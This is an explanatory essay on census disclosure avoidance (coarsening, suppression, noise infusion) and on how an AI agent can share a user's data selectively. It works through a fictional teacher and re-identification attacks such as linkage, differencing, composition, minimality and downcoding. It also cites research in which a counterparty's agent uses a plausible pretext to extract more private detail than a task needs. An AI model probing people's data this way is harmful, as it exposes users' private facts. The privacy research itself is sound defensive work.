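# What census disclosure avoidance teaches about AI agents sharing user data selectively

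## What a census bureau and a personal AI agent each have to protect

An AI agent is a system that acts for a user and exchanges messages with other parties to complete tasks such as booking a trip, finding a home or applying for an insurance policy. Each of these parties, whether a business, a person or another AI agent, is a counterparty, and nearly every counterparty needs to learn something about the user. The agent can usually choose how precisely to answer. For example, it can truthfully describe a 43-year-old woman as 43, "in her forties" or "an adult". Can it choose answers that get the task done without letting anyone identify the user or work out the exact facts behind the vague answers?

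Statistical agencies have faced a similar problem for half a century. They collect detailed records from people who have little choice about answering, then publish as much as they safely can. Their methods for keeping the published figures from exposing anyone are called disclosure avoidance, or statistical disclosure limitation. As early as the 1970 Census, the US Census Bureau withheld certain tables depending on how many people or households an area contained, according to *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation.

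### The duty of confidentiality

In the United States, federal law imposes this duty. Under section 8 of the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census*, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau, may give outsiders tabulations only if they do not disclose what any particular respondent reported. Nobody may use information supplied under that section to a respondent's detriment, except to prosecute violations of the census law. Under section 9, officials may use the answers only for statistical purposes, may not publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of one person or business, and may not let anyone but sworn staff examine individual reports. Under section 214, which appears on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, an employee who breaks these rules faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both.

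A census agency could protect people's answers perfectly by publishing nothing, but then there would be no point in a census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the Census* (2020), a technical note for statistical offices in other countries, describes protecting answers and publishing useful data as potentially in direct opposition, since people answer truthfully only if they believe the agency will keep their answers safe, and the answers are worth collecting only if the agency releases something useful. The agency releases tabulations, which are counts and other summaries, such as the number of people aged 40 to 49 in a county. It also releases microdata, which are records of single persons or households, stripped of names and addresses and usually limited to a small sample. The full US census records stay closed for 72 years.

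### A teacher, three counterparties and some terms

A fictional user, a 43-year-old special-education teacher in a town of 9,000 people, has asked her agent to find her a flat, get her an insurance quote and book her a clinic appointment. The landlord wants to know whether she can pay the rent, the insurer asks for her age, occupation and address, and the clinic asks why she needs to be seen. Her agent can read her mail, calendar and files, so it has the exact answers to these questions and to many others that none of the three has a legitimate reason to ask.

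Her age, occupation and town are quasi-identifiers, details that don't name her but together help to single her out. How far they do so depends on the size, k, of her anonymity set, the group of people who fit everything disclosed so far. Suppose the town has ten special-education teachers, three of them in their forties, and she is the only one who is 43. For a landlord who knows only her job and town, k = 10. Learning that she is in her forties cuts k to 3, and learning her exact age cuts it to 1.

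Agencies worry about two kinds of attack on the data they publish, and both can also expose the teacher. Linkage matches a set of attributes to a named person through another source that lists some of the same attributes. The landlord could compare "special-education teacher, 43" with the school's staff page and the results of a local charity run, which list runners by name and age, and learn her name. Reconstruction needs no outside source. It works out the underlying records from several published answers, each of which seemed safe on its own. If the town publishes the total pay of its ten special-education teachers, $620,000, and elsewhere the total for the nine who work full time, $590,000, anyone can subtract to learn that the part-timer earns $30,000. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) describes an attempt at the same kind of inference,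 with far more elaborate mathematics, on the published tables of the 2010 Census. The Census Bureau's 2020 note uses different terms. It applies "database reconstruction attack" to matching a field against public data, which is linkage as defined here, and calls the subtraction of overlapping results a differencing attack.

An agency can defend against these attacks by making its figures vaguer, leaving some out, or altering them. The first method, coarsening, gives a less precise but true value, as when an agency rounds a number, merges small areas or reports "40 to 49" for 43. It is the closest of the three to the agent's situation, and researchers have already applied it to agents. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) arranges the possible answers to a question as a tree, an idea long established in database anonymization. Its geography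 tree runs from North America down to the United States, California and San Francisco. A user can then set a disclosure ceiling, the finest level of detail that the agent may reveal. Saying that the user is "from California" would exceed a country-level ceiling, even without naming the city, but would be fine under a state-level one.

Suppression means withholding a value. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, gives the example of an agency that declines to publish any count below five. An AI agent suppresses a value by not answering the question.

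Noise infusion means changing data at random before release. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines it as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. More broadly, the term also covers synthetic records and swapping, in which an agency exchanges details between similar households. PRB reports that in the 2010 Census, the Bureau swapped the data of a white married couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household, so the published data for the island showed a couple who did not live there.

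### Where the two settings match

The parts of the census problem line up with the parts of the agent's problem as follows.

| Census | Personal agent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | User | The teacher |
| Statistical agency | Agent | The AI system acting for her |
| Published table | Message | "Tenant in her forties, steady job in education" |
| Data user | Counterparty | Landlord, insurer, clinic |

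The Bureau and the agent both hold exact records and release a less exact version to recipients who may already know other things, and neither can be sure what those things are. Caution also has a downside for both, since a table with too little detail is useless to a planner and a message with too little detail gets the teacher no quote. The analogy holds this far, which is why the technical vocabulary transfers so easily. But the agent's position differs in four ways, each of which affects which census methods will work for it.

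**The recipient of data from an AI agent often knows who the user is.** A census respondent is one of millions, and the worst outcome is that a reader matches a name to a record. The Census Bureau's note calls this identity disclosure and distinguishes it from attribute disclosure, in which the published figures reveal a further fact about someone. Attribute disclosure can happen without identity disclosure. If a report states that every member of an ethnic group lives in one region, it identifies no individual record, but anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group learns roughly where that person lives.

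The teacher, by contrast, may start out anonymous while her agent collects offers, and at that stage the size of her anonymity set matters a good deal. Once she signs a lease, the landlord has her name, and being vague about her age will not make her anonymous again. The agent can still protect whatever the landlord has not been told. If it has said only that she is in her forties, the landlord is left with ten possible ages. The legal protection also differs, because Title 13 prevents census answers from being used against the people who gave them, whereas an insurer asks about the teacher in order to decide what to charge her.

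**The counterparty can ask again.** A bureau plans its releases and can compare all its tables before publishing any. The Census Bureau's note recommends risk assessments before the count, an outside review, another internal assessment once the data are in, and finally trial attacks by the agency on its own data. An agent answers one question at a time, and the counterparty can use each answer to choose the next question. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* that the danger in such a conversation lies less in any one message than in the information the other side accumulates, because the requests look like ordinary business.

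*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) simulates dealings between a user's agent and the agents of travel, property and insurance firms. In one example, a household needs a spare room because the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver. The property firm needs to know only "Needs guest accommodation for family visits", but its agent asks for detailed visiting patterns, saying they would help it suggest the best layout. This request is harder to refuse than a demand for a bank password because it is on topic and the reason is somewhat plausible.

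The contrast is one of degree. Some agencies let researchers query their data online, and the Census Bureau advises in its note that extra protection should start automatically when similar tables are requested many times. Still, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) observe in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, that older privacy methods were designed for stored data and one-time releases, and that each needs rethinking for an agent that discloses data over many steps.

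**The agent has to tell the truth.** A planner reading census tables wants the pattern across thousands of households and loses little if the bureau swaps one couple on an island for another. An insurer wants the exact fact it will use to price a policy. If the agent changes the teacher's age to 41, it puts a false statement in her application, and she will have to answer for it when she makes a claim. This leaves the agent mainly with coarsening and suppression, the same two methods the Census Bureau was left with after the Department of Commerce banned noise from its statistical products in June 2026.

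**The agent cannot check how rare its user's details are.** This may be the most awkward of the four differences. A bureau holds everyone's records, so it can check how rare a combination is before it publishes. For some of its public microdata, according to the Census Bureau's note, each category of a variable must contain at least 10,000 people or households. The teacher's agent holds only her record. To judge whether "in her forties" is vague enough, it would need the figures above (ten special-education teachers, three in their forties), and it has no register to get them from.

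Public statistics help the agent only a little. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, provides one-year estimates for areas of at least 65,000 people and a smaller supplemental set for areas of at least 20,000 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates*, 2026). A town of 9,000 falls below both thresholds, so the agent would have to use figures pooled over five years, if they cover her occupation in enough detail at all. The same age band that hides a teacher in Chicago may expose one in this town, and the agent could send the same message in both cases without any sign that something was wrong.

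### Which facts belong with which counterparty

Before the agent decides how precisely to state a fact, it has to decide whether this counterparty should have the fact at all. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced the usual framework for that decision, contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a flow means specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms under which it is shared. Breaking those norms violates privacy even if the fact was never a secret.

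By this test, the agent may share the teacher's symptoms with the clinic. It would be wrong for the agent to remember them and mention them to the landlord to explain why she wants a ground-floor flat, even though she gave it the information freely. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this contextual migration. Title 13 applies a similar rule to one setting, the census, by limiting the use of people's answers to the statistical purposes for which they supplied them.

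An agent can reveal a protected fact without stating it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's messages before it sends them, lists three ways an agent can violate privacy: it states the fact or gives more detail than the task requires; its message reaches too wide an audience, for instance through a shared calendar entry; or it omits the fact but includes enough related information for the recipient to deduce it. In the third case, an agent might tell a landlord that its user cannot view the flat on Tuesday because of an appointment at the oncology department, and the landlord may infer a cancer diagnosis that the message never mentions.

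The user's data is also not already sorted into what the agent should and should not share. Gomaa and colleagues divide it into what is unrelated to the task, what is related but private, and what is useful if the agent states it in general terms. One of their invented emails, from a woman to her partner about buying a house, contains all three. The agent should tell the property firm that the couple need two or three bedrooms and can cover the closing costs. Her father's employer is irrelevant, and the date of their fertility consultation should stay private, although it helps explain the bedrooms. A filter that could only pass or block the whole email would either reveal private details or withhold what the firm needs.

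Researchers disagree about how well contextual integrity suits agents that work across many settings at once. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some want the theory revised or replaced, while others think its central intuition is sound and only its application needs to change. In either case, the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a defence of the theory, concedes that norms do not govern every possible flow, so whether a given flow is appropriate can be indeterminate. For example, renting a flat has fairly settled customs about references and proof of income, but none that would tell the teacher's agent how to reply when a landlord's agent asks how often her parents come to stay.

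## Coarsening: how vague answers protect, and how they combine into precise ones

Once the teacher's agent has decided that a landlord may know something about her age, it still has to choose how precise an answer to give. Statistical agencies make this choice in advance. They arrange the possible values of an attribute in levels, from broad to narrow, and fix the level at which they will publish. This arrangement is called an attribute hierarchy. For example, a city lies within a state and a state within a country, and an age of 43 lies within 40 to 44, which lies within 40 to 49, which lies within "adult". Coarsening a value means moving it up one or more levels, and more people fit the answer at each step.

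### Levels, bands and cut-offs

The smallest areas in the 2010 Census were about eleven million census blocks, which make up tracts, which in turn make up counties. About six million blocks had residents, in some cases only one. The Census Bureau gave less detail about age for smaller areas. According to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, its county and tract tables counted people by single year of age up to 99, while most of its block tables used 23 age bands, five years wide for most of adult life. An agent can likewise give less detail about one thing when it gives more about another. A clinic needs the teacher's exact age but could manage with her town, while a courier needs her street but not her age.

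The last age band in the block tables was "85 and over". In top-coding, an agency similarly replaces every value above a cut-off with the cut-off itself or with "this much or more". Few people are 97 or earn ten million dollars a year, so an exact figure at the top of a scale is more likely to identify someone than one in the middle.

The Bureau had stricter rules for the 2010 microdata. It named only areas with at least 100,000 people, so a record from the teacher's town of 9,000 would have carried the label of a larger surrounding area. After swapping records between households, it also released only a 10% sample, top-coded selected variables, merged some detailed categories, replaced certain values with synthetic ones and altered ages in large households. Coarsening was one protection among several. Mather notes in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* that agencies have long rounded figures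 and merged areas, but generally alongside other techniques and not as the main defence.

Fujita and colleagues built hierarchies of four attributes for AI agents, with 323 values in all. The age hierarchy goes from three life phases to seven decades to 50 exact ages, and the occupation hierarchy goes from four sectors down to 44 jobs. A message breaks a disclosure ceiling if a reader can work out the attribute more precisely than the ceiling allows.

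Indirect hints also reveal information, like the oncology appointment that let a landlord infer a diagnosis. A message that mentions forty-five years of work experience shows that its subject is in the oldest life phase. A description of duties that belong to only one occupation reveals the job without naming it.

A level with a broader name also has to cover more real possibilities than the level below it. Fujita and colleagues added three extra ethnic groups to their hierarchy so that no category would contain just one member, since such a category reveals as much as the member does. An agent cannot add members to a real-world category. If the teacher's town has only one school, "works at a school in the town" identifies her employer as surely as the school's name would.

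### Groups of k, and what they fail to hide

The best-known test of whether data is coarse enough is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k records. If k is 5 and only one record has the values "woman, 43, special-education teacher", the data holder replaces the age with an age range, and then the job with a broader category, until at least four other records share the same values.

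This hides which record belongs to a person, but it can still reveal sensitive facts about them. Suppose the teacher's clinic publishes a 5-anonymous table of patients with age band, sex, district and diagnosis, and all five women in their forties from her district have breast cancer. A neighbour who knows that she attends the clinic cannot tell which of the five records is hers, but still learns her diagnosis because it is the same in all five.

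Researchers have proposed stricter tests to close this gap. One, l-diversity, requires several different sensitive values within each group. A simple count of different values is not enough, because five women with five different cancers would pass and the neighbour would still learn that the teacher has cancer. Another test, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table.

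Once a counterparty knows the user's name, the size of the group matters less than what the counterparty can do with the band. If the insurer charges everyone between 40 and 49 the same premium, "in her forties" works as well as "43" for setting the teacher's premium. The vaguer answer will not lower her premium, and it protects her only against other uses of her exact age, such as later matching her insurance record with data held by someone else.

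### Counting what an answer gives away

The size of the group also lets us measure disclosure in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one person among N takes log₂(N) bits. The 2010 Census counted 308,745,538 people, so 28.2 bits are enough to single out one US resident. A trait that a fraction p of the population shares supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so a trait shared by half the population supplies 1 bit and a trait shared by one person in a thousand supplies about 10.

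For the teacher, using the invented counts for her town and the 2010 national total, the sums look like this.

| What the counterparty learns | People who still fit | Bits this answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 308,745,538 | 0 |
| She lives in the town | 9,000 | 15.1 |
| She teaches special education | 10 | 9.8 |
| She is in her forties | 3 | 1.7 |
| She is 43 | 1 | 1.6 |

Her town and her job account for nearly 25 of the 28.2 bits, so an agent that withholds her exact age but names both is protecting the smallest part of the total. If 300 of the town's residents work in education, replacing "special-education teacher" with "works in education" would raise the number of candidates from ten to 300 and reveal 4.9 fewer bits. Withholding her age altogether would reduce the total by less than that.

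The table uses local counts, which the agent doesn't have. It can look up national shares and multiply them, but this assumes that the traits are independent. In the 2010 Census, women made up 50.8% of the population and people in their forties 14.1%, which gives 1.0 and 2.8 bits. If the agent applies both shares to the town's ten special-education teachers, it will estimate that 0.7 people fit. But both shares are probably too low for this group, since most special-education teachers are women and nearly all are of working age. The three teachers in their forties might well all be women, in which case three people fit and the agent has overstated the exposure by about 2 bits. It might then withhold a fairly harmless answer.

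The opposite mistake, underestimating what an answer reveals, does more damage. Suppose only one of the ten teachers is a man, and he uses an agent too. Based on national shares, mentioning his sex adds 1 bit and leaves about five candidates, but it actually adds 3.3 bits and leaves only him. The correct calculation uses each trait's share among the people who already fit the earlier answers, so traits a and b together supply log₂(1/p(a)) + log₂(1/p(b given a)) bits. National tables seldom give p(b given a) for a combination as narrow as sex among the special-education teachers of one small town.

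### Ranges that cross

Now suppose the teacher's agent deals with three counterparties instead of one, and all three ask about her age. It tells the landlord that she is in her forties, the insurer that she is under 45, and the clinic that she is over 42. Every answer is true, and each leaves at least ten possible ages, but anyone who has all three knows that she is 43 or 44. Answers can be combined without a conspiracy. A letting platform that also sells insurance, for example, would have two of them in its own files.

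The answers combine into a precise one because their cut-offs fall in different places. Suppose the agent instead takes every answer from one fixed hierarchy, in which any two bands either nest or do not overlap. Any two bands that contain the teacher's true age must then nest, and their overlap is the narrower band. However many answers the counterparties pool, they therefore learn no more about her age than the finest band the agent gave any of them.

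Keeping to the hierarchy takes some discipline, since counterparties like to choose their own cut-offs. Someone who can ask "is she under this age?" without limit needs only six questions to find an exact age between 18 and 81. An agent with fixed bands would answer "is she under 45?" with "she is in her forties", which adds nothing for someone who already knows that. If the insurer cannot quote without an answer, the agent can split the band into 40 to 44 and 45 to 49 and give the one that contains her age, which keeps the bands nested. The agent should then assume that her age is known to within five years, which is still better than within two.

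The rule protects her less when one counterparty has a good reason to know the exact value, as a clinic may when it asks for her date of birth. The finest band is then a single day, and her vaguer answers to the other counterparties protect her only as long as they don't get the clinic's records.

The 2010 Census contains an example of the nested case. For every block, table P12 counted men and women in the 23 age bands, and table P14 counted people under 20 by single year of age. Together they divide each block's residents into 38 age groups, because twenty single years replace P12's five bands below age 20. Because the bands nest, the pair is only as precise at any age as the more detailed table. A 43-year-old is still somewhere between 40 and 44, but P14 lists a seven-year-old as seven, so P12's band of 5 to 9 no longer hides that child's age. According to *A Simulated Reconstruction*,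 38 groups make enough people unique within their block for an attacker to match rebuilt records to named people.

### Totals that cross

A fixed hierarchy limits what counterparties learn about one attribute, but a reader can still combine totals grouped by different attributes. Dwork (2026) wrote *An American privacy emergency* to oppose the June 2026 order that made coarsening the preferred method for US economic and census statistics. Dwork shows how such totals can be combined using a county with four beer businesses, extending an example by Nathan Goldschlag, a former Census Bureau researcher. North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. A figure for any single business would reveal how many people it employs, so the agency publishes only totals that cover two businesses.

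With invented staff numbers, the published totals are these. The letters stand for the four figures that the agency wants to keep secret.

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | w | x | 19 |
| South Bend | y | z | 25 |
| Published total | 32 | 12 | |

The four equations don't give exact values for the four unknowns, because one equation is redundant. The two town totals add up to 44 and so do the two industry totals, so anyone who has three of these totals can calculate the fourth. If every business has at least one employee, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 8 to 18. That range may already be narrower than the agency intended.

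One more total of the right kind reveals the exact number of employees at all four businesses, even though each total covers two of them. In Dwork's county, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are both publicly owned. Suppose a table of publicly owned beer businesses gives a total of 17 employees, so w + z = 17. Subtracting South Bend's total from the brewing total gives w − z = 32 − 25 = 7. Adding the two equations gives 2w = 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. It follows that the North Bend bottler has 7, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottler 5.

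Dwork assumes, for simplicity, that the person doing the sums owns none of the businesses. An owner would not need the fifth total. The owner of the North Bend brewery, for example, knows that w is 12 and can get the other three numbers from the table by subtraction. Counterparties are often in this position because they already know something about the user from elsewhere.

A personal agent can create the same kind of equations. The teacher might have a salary, some income from private tutoring and a little rent from a lodger who will move with her. Her agent never gives any of these amounts separately. It tells the landlord that salary and tutoring come to $70,000 a year, the insurer that tutoring and the lodger's rent come to $15,000, and the clinic, which sets fees by income, that salary and the lodger's rent come to $65,000. Adding the three answers counts each amount twice, so her total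 income is half of $150,000, or $75,000. Subtracting each answer from that total gives $5,000 from the lodger, $60,000 in salary and $10,000 from tutoring.

If the agent rounds every answer to the nearest $10,000, the equations yield ranges instead of exact amounts. But each further total that includes the same amounts can narrow those ranges, and the agent can't easily tell how close it is to revealing the figures unless it solves the same equations the counterparties would.

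### Separate releases about the same person

Tables from two organisations can together expose someone even if neither organisation has made a mistake by its own standards. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes such an attack, which requires two organisations that hold data about some of the same people and anonymize it independently.

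Suppose the teacher has visited both her local clinic and a hospital for the same complaint, and each publishes a table of its patients. In the clinic's table, five records match her age band, sex and district, with diagnoses of asthma, diabetes, migraine, anaemia and arthritis. In the hospital's table, six records match her, with diagnoses of migraine, gallstones, a fractured wrist, epilepsy, pneumonia and kidney disease. Both tables are 5-anonymous, and both groups are varied enough to pass a test of diversity. An employer who knows her age and district, and that she went to both places, will find that migraine is the only diagnosis in both groups.

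Fixed age bands would not have prevented this, because the overlap is in the diagnoses. A larger k within each table might not have helped either, although larger groups do make a second shared diagnosis more likely. Ganta and colleagues found in experiments that even a simple version of the attack breached privacy under k-anonymity and under several methods proposed to improve on it. The problem is that k-anonymity is a property of one table, so two tables that each have it may not have it jointly.

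The clinic and the hospital could have avoided the problem by comparing their tables before publishing, but each would have had to know about the other's. A personal agent has an advantage here because it sends all of its own messages and can compare a new answer with every earlier one. But it cannot see what the school, the bank or the teacher's friends have told the same counterparties.

### Age ranges on phones

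Phone platforms already coarsen some facts about users before sharing them. Laws in Texas, Brazil and elsewhere now require app stores to tell developers roughly how old their users are. In September 2025 Apple released Declared Age Range, which lets an app request a user's age range but never gives it a date of birth. Google's equivalent for Android is Play Age Signals.

Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app* describes a system in which the developer names up to three ages that matter to the app. If they are 13 and 16, the system returns "12 or under" for a nine-year-old, "13 to 15" for a 14-year-old and "16 or over" for a 42-year-old. Each range must span at least two years. No cut-off may be higher than the local age of adulthood, which is top-coding again, at a much lower age than the census used. Parents can choose whether a child's range can be shared always, only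 after asking each time, or never.

A census describes people as they were on one day, but a phone's answer about a child's age has to change as the child grows up. The date of that change can reveal more than the answer. If the system always returned the current range, an app could request it every morning. When the answer changed from "12 or under" to "13 to 15", the developer would learn that the child had turned 13 that day, and so would know the exact date of birth.

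Apple prevents this by revealing a new range, by default, only on an anniversary of the day the user first shared one with the app. If a child first shares a range on 10 March and turns 13 on 2 June, the app will continue to receive "12 or under" until the following 10 March. The day of the change then depends on when the child first shared a range, not on the birthday.

The developer still learns something from the change. A child who was 12 or under a year ago and is 13 or over today must be exactly 13, even though the range given is "13 to 15". Apple hides the day of the birthday but cannot stop a developer who keeps the old answer from comparing it with the new one. The protection also makes the child wait nine months for the features for 13-year-olds. Users can avoid the wait by sharing their age range again at once. Apple gives the example of a child who does so on the weekend after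 a birthday, which would tell the developer the date to within a few days.

Google delays updating the stored age range until two to eight weeks after the birthday, according to its *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. A developer who checks daily and sees the range change can therefore place the birthday within a window of about six weeks. Identifying one day in a year takes 8.5 bits, and a six-week window leaves at most 5.4 of them hidden. Apple's anniversary rule leaves all 8.5 hidden as long as the child does not share again early.

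When developers choose their own cut-offs, overlapping ranges can again reveal an exact age. In an example from PPC Land's *Declared Age Range*, an app that sets cut-offs at 13, 15 and 18 receives "13 to 14" for a 14-year-old. Another app might set them at 14 and 16 and receive "14 to 15" for the same child. Both ranges meet the two-year minimum, but if the developers combine them, they will know that the child is 14. Android's default ranges are the same for every app: 0 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Google's *Understand age signals responses* adds that developers may replace these with up to three minimum ages, at least two years apart, and may change them only once a year. The annual limit makes it hard for one developer to find a child's age by moving the cut-offs gradually, but it doesn't stop two developers with different cut-offs from combining their ranges.

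PPC Land reports that where the law requires age ranges, Apple ignores the developer's cut-offs and uses the categories in the statute. In Texas these are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adults. Every app then receives the same bands, so pooling the answers from several apps on one day reveals no more than a single answer does. The user may lose the right to refuse, though developers have told Apple that some Texas users can still decline, in which case the app receives no age range.

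## Withholding an attribute, and what the gap reveals

When a phone user declines to share an age range, the app receives no age but learns that the user declined. Any agency or agent that suppresses a value leaves a similar gap. Sometimes the recipient can work out the missing value from the figures around it. Even when those don't help, the recipient may be able to infer why the value is missing, and the reason can reveal the value.

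### Filling a gap by subtraction

Suppose a county publishes how many patients in each of its three towns have each of three conditions, and withholds any count below five. Only one count is that small.

| | Asthma | Diabetes | Epilepsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 14 | 9 | withheld | 26 |
| Centre | 11 | 16 | 8 | 35 |
| South | 20 | 12 | 7 | 39 |
| Total | 45 | 37 | 18 | 100 |

The blank protects nobody, because a reader can calculate the missing count as 26 − 14 − 9 = 3. The county must therefore withhold a second count in North's row, such as the 9 for diabetes. But a reader can still recover the 9 from the diabetes column and the 3 from the epilepsy column, so the county must also withhold another count in each of those columns. Withholding South's 12 and 7 does this with the fewest patients lost from the table. Statisticians call withholding the small count primary suppression,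 and withholding the other three complementary suppression.

With all four counts withheld, North could have anywhere from 0 to 10 epilepsy patients. A reader who knows the threshold can also rule out 5, because the other three missing counts would then be 7, 14 and 5. None of the four would be below the threshold, so the county would have had no reason to withhold anything.

A personal agent makes the same mistake if it gives a landlord the teacher's total income and every part of it except the rent her lodger pays. To protect the rent figure, the agent would also have to withhold the total or one of the other amounts.

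### What suppression would have done to redistricting

After each census, US states redraw their electoral districts using counts of residents by race and voting age for every census block. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, by current and former Census Bureau staff and contractors, tests how much of this data would survive suppression by applying the rules of the 1980 Census to the 2010 results. It first merges the 63 racial categories into seven, because with all 63 the rules would have removed nearly every table.

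In the simplest race tables, the 1980 rules changed any count of 1 or 2 to zero. The rules for voting-age residents were stricter, removing an area's whole table if any racial or ethnic group there had between 1 and 14 members. According to the paper, 83.8% of populated blocks would lose the table of voting-age residents by race, and 87.7% would lose the one that also separated Hispanic from non-Hispanic residents. The second table would also disappear for 84.2% of counties, because one small group is enough to remove everyone else's figures. Tables on other subjects would disappear for the 38.7% of blocks with fewer than 15 residents.

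Redistricting would then be impossible. When the Bureau publishes the data, nobody knows where the new boundaries will run, so mapmakers need counts for blocks that they can assemble into districts of nearly equal population. The districts must also comply with the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Bureau knew of the redistricting problem in 1980, and it was one of the main reasons the Bureau switched to swapping in 1990.

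The test covers one old set of rules and was published in defense of the noise-based system that the Bureau had chosen instead. A gentler threshold would have removed less. But the test applied only primary suppression, which offers no provable protection to people who are unique in their block, and adding complementary suppression would have removed more. Even the Department of Commerce's 2026 order, which bans noise, treats suppression as a last resort.

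### "Prefer not to say"

An agent that answers one question for one landlord has to decide when to refuse, even though it has no row totals to protect. Suppose the landlord asks whether the teacher has ever been evicted. She has, once, many years ago. Her agent has been told to answer truthfully unless the truth would hurt her, in which case it says "prefer not to say". For a tenant with a clean record, an agent with the same instructions would answer "no". A landlord who has dealt with a few of these agents will therefore take the refusal as a yes.

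Data publishers have made the same mistake in a less obvious form. *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2007) describes a table of seven patients, two of whom have HIV. Andre and Kim share one set of quasi-identifiers, say a birth date in November 1930, and the other five share another, say December 1930. The publisher's rule is that at most half of the patients in any group may have HIV. If the table breaks the rule, the publisher merges the two months into one group. Otherwise it leaves them separate to keep as much detail as possible.

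Suppose the publisher merges the two birth months into one group. Someone with a list of the seven patients and their birth months can work out why. If both people with HIV were born in December, they would be two of the five patients born that month, which the rule allows. If one was born in each month, they would be one of two patients and one of five, which the rule also allows. The publisher would have left the months separate in either case, so both people with HIV must have been born in the other month, and the only patients born then are Andre and Kim.

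Wong and colleagues call this a minimality attack, because it relies on the publisher's practice of coarsening no more than necessary. Their experiments showed that it is a practical concern on real datasets. Their remedy starts from k-anonymity, which ignores diagnoses when it forms groups. Ignoring diagnoses is normally a weakness, as with the five women who all had breast cancer, but here it helps, because a grouping made without looking at diagnoses can't reveal anything about them. Further steps then protect the groups in which too many people share a sensitive value. In the experiments, the combined method lost about as much information as a good method for k-anonymity alone.

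They compare the problem to timing attacks in cryptography, in which an attacker measures how long a computer takes to respond and deduces something about its secret key. In 2003, Boneh and Brumley used such an attack over a network to recover a web server's private key within hours. One defence is to make every response take the same time. An agent needs a similar precaution, because if it answers most questions at once but stops to consult the teacher whenever the answer is embarrassing, the landlord can learn something from the delay alone.

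*Publishing Microdata with a Robust Privacy Guarantee* (2012) notes that the minimality attack applies only to methods whose decisions depend on particular sensitive values, and that even those methods can easily avert it. *Transparent Anonymization* (2010), however, argues that blocking minimality attacks is not enough, because a reader who knows the method can easily devise others, and that a method should protect people even from readers who know exactly how it works. It is sensible to assume that an agent faces such readers, because the same product may act for thousands of users, and a landlord can sign up as one of them and see what it refuses to answer.

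### Reversing an answer that is only as vague as necessary

Vague answers can leak information in the same way as refusals. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) introduces downcoding, an attack that recovers some of the detail a publisher removed by coarsening a table. It works against publishers who coarsen values along a fixed hierarchy and coarsen no record further than their privacy rule requires.

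For example, suppose a publisher can list age as "under 40", "40 or over" or the broader "any age", and every record must match at least one other. It publishes a matching pair of records, both marked "any age". If both people were under 40, or both were 40 or over, the publisher could have used the narrower category and the records would still have matched. The pair must therefore consist of one person under 40 and one who is 40 or over, which the table was supposed to hide.

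Cohen proves that every method with these two properties is vulnerable to downcoding on some kinds of data. The attack works even if the publisher treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, so l-diversity and t-closeness do not prevent it. With one fairly natural kind of data, in which values form clusters, the attacker can almost always recover finer values for at least three-eighths of the attributes in a fixed share of the records. With a more contrived kind, the attacker can recover finer values for every attribute of every record, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

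These results show what can happen, but not that a typical published table is exposed. The proofs need tables with many attributes, an attacker who knows the general distribution of the data, and a hierarchy chosen to suit it. Cohen did not test the attack on real anonymization software. Most free packages use hierarchies, but Cohen knows of none that guarantees the least possible coarsening.

The simple version is enough to cause trouble for the teacher's agent. Suppose it names a user's job if at least 20 people in the town share it, and otherwise gives only the sector. It tells the landlord that she "works in education", which is true of 300 people in the town. If 250 of them are classroom teachers, assistants and others whose jobs are common enough to name, the landlord can rule them out, and her anonymity set shrinks from 300 to 50. An agent that always gave landlords only the sector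 would have kept all 300. So the agent has to fix the level of detail in advance, as well as taking its answers from a fixed hierarchy.

### Refusals that the asker could have predicted

A refusal can even reveal facts that nobody asked about. Suppose the agent may not disclose what the teacher earned from tutoring in any single month, but tells the landlord that she earned $2,700 over the last three months. The landlord then asks for the highest monthly figure. If it was $1,200, the agent could safely say so, because the landlord would not know which month it was. The answer would reveal a month's earnings only if the highest figure were $900, since three months that total $2,700 and never exceed $900 must all be exactly $900. If the agent refuses for that reason, the landlord learns all three figures. This adapts the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim's "sum/max" example in the University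 of Texas at Austin lecture *Query Auditing*.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution in 2005 and published a longer version as *Denials leak information* (2013). They study a system that receives questions one at a time and either answers truthfully or refuses. Older methods could check whether a finished list of true answers had exposed anyone, but using them to decide whether to answer each new question is unsafe because refusals also reveal information.

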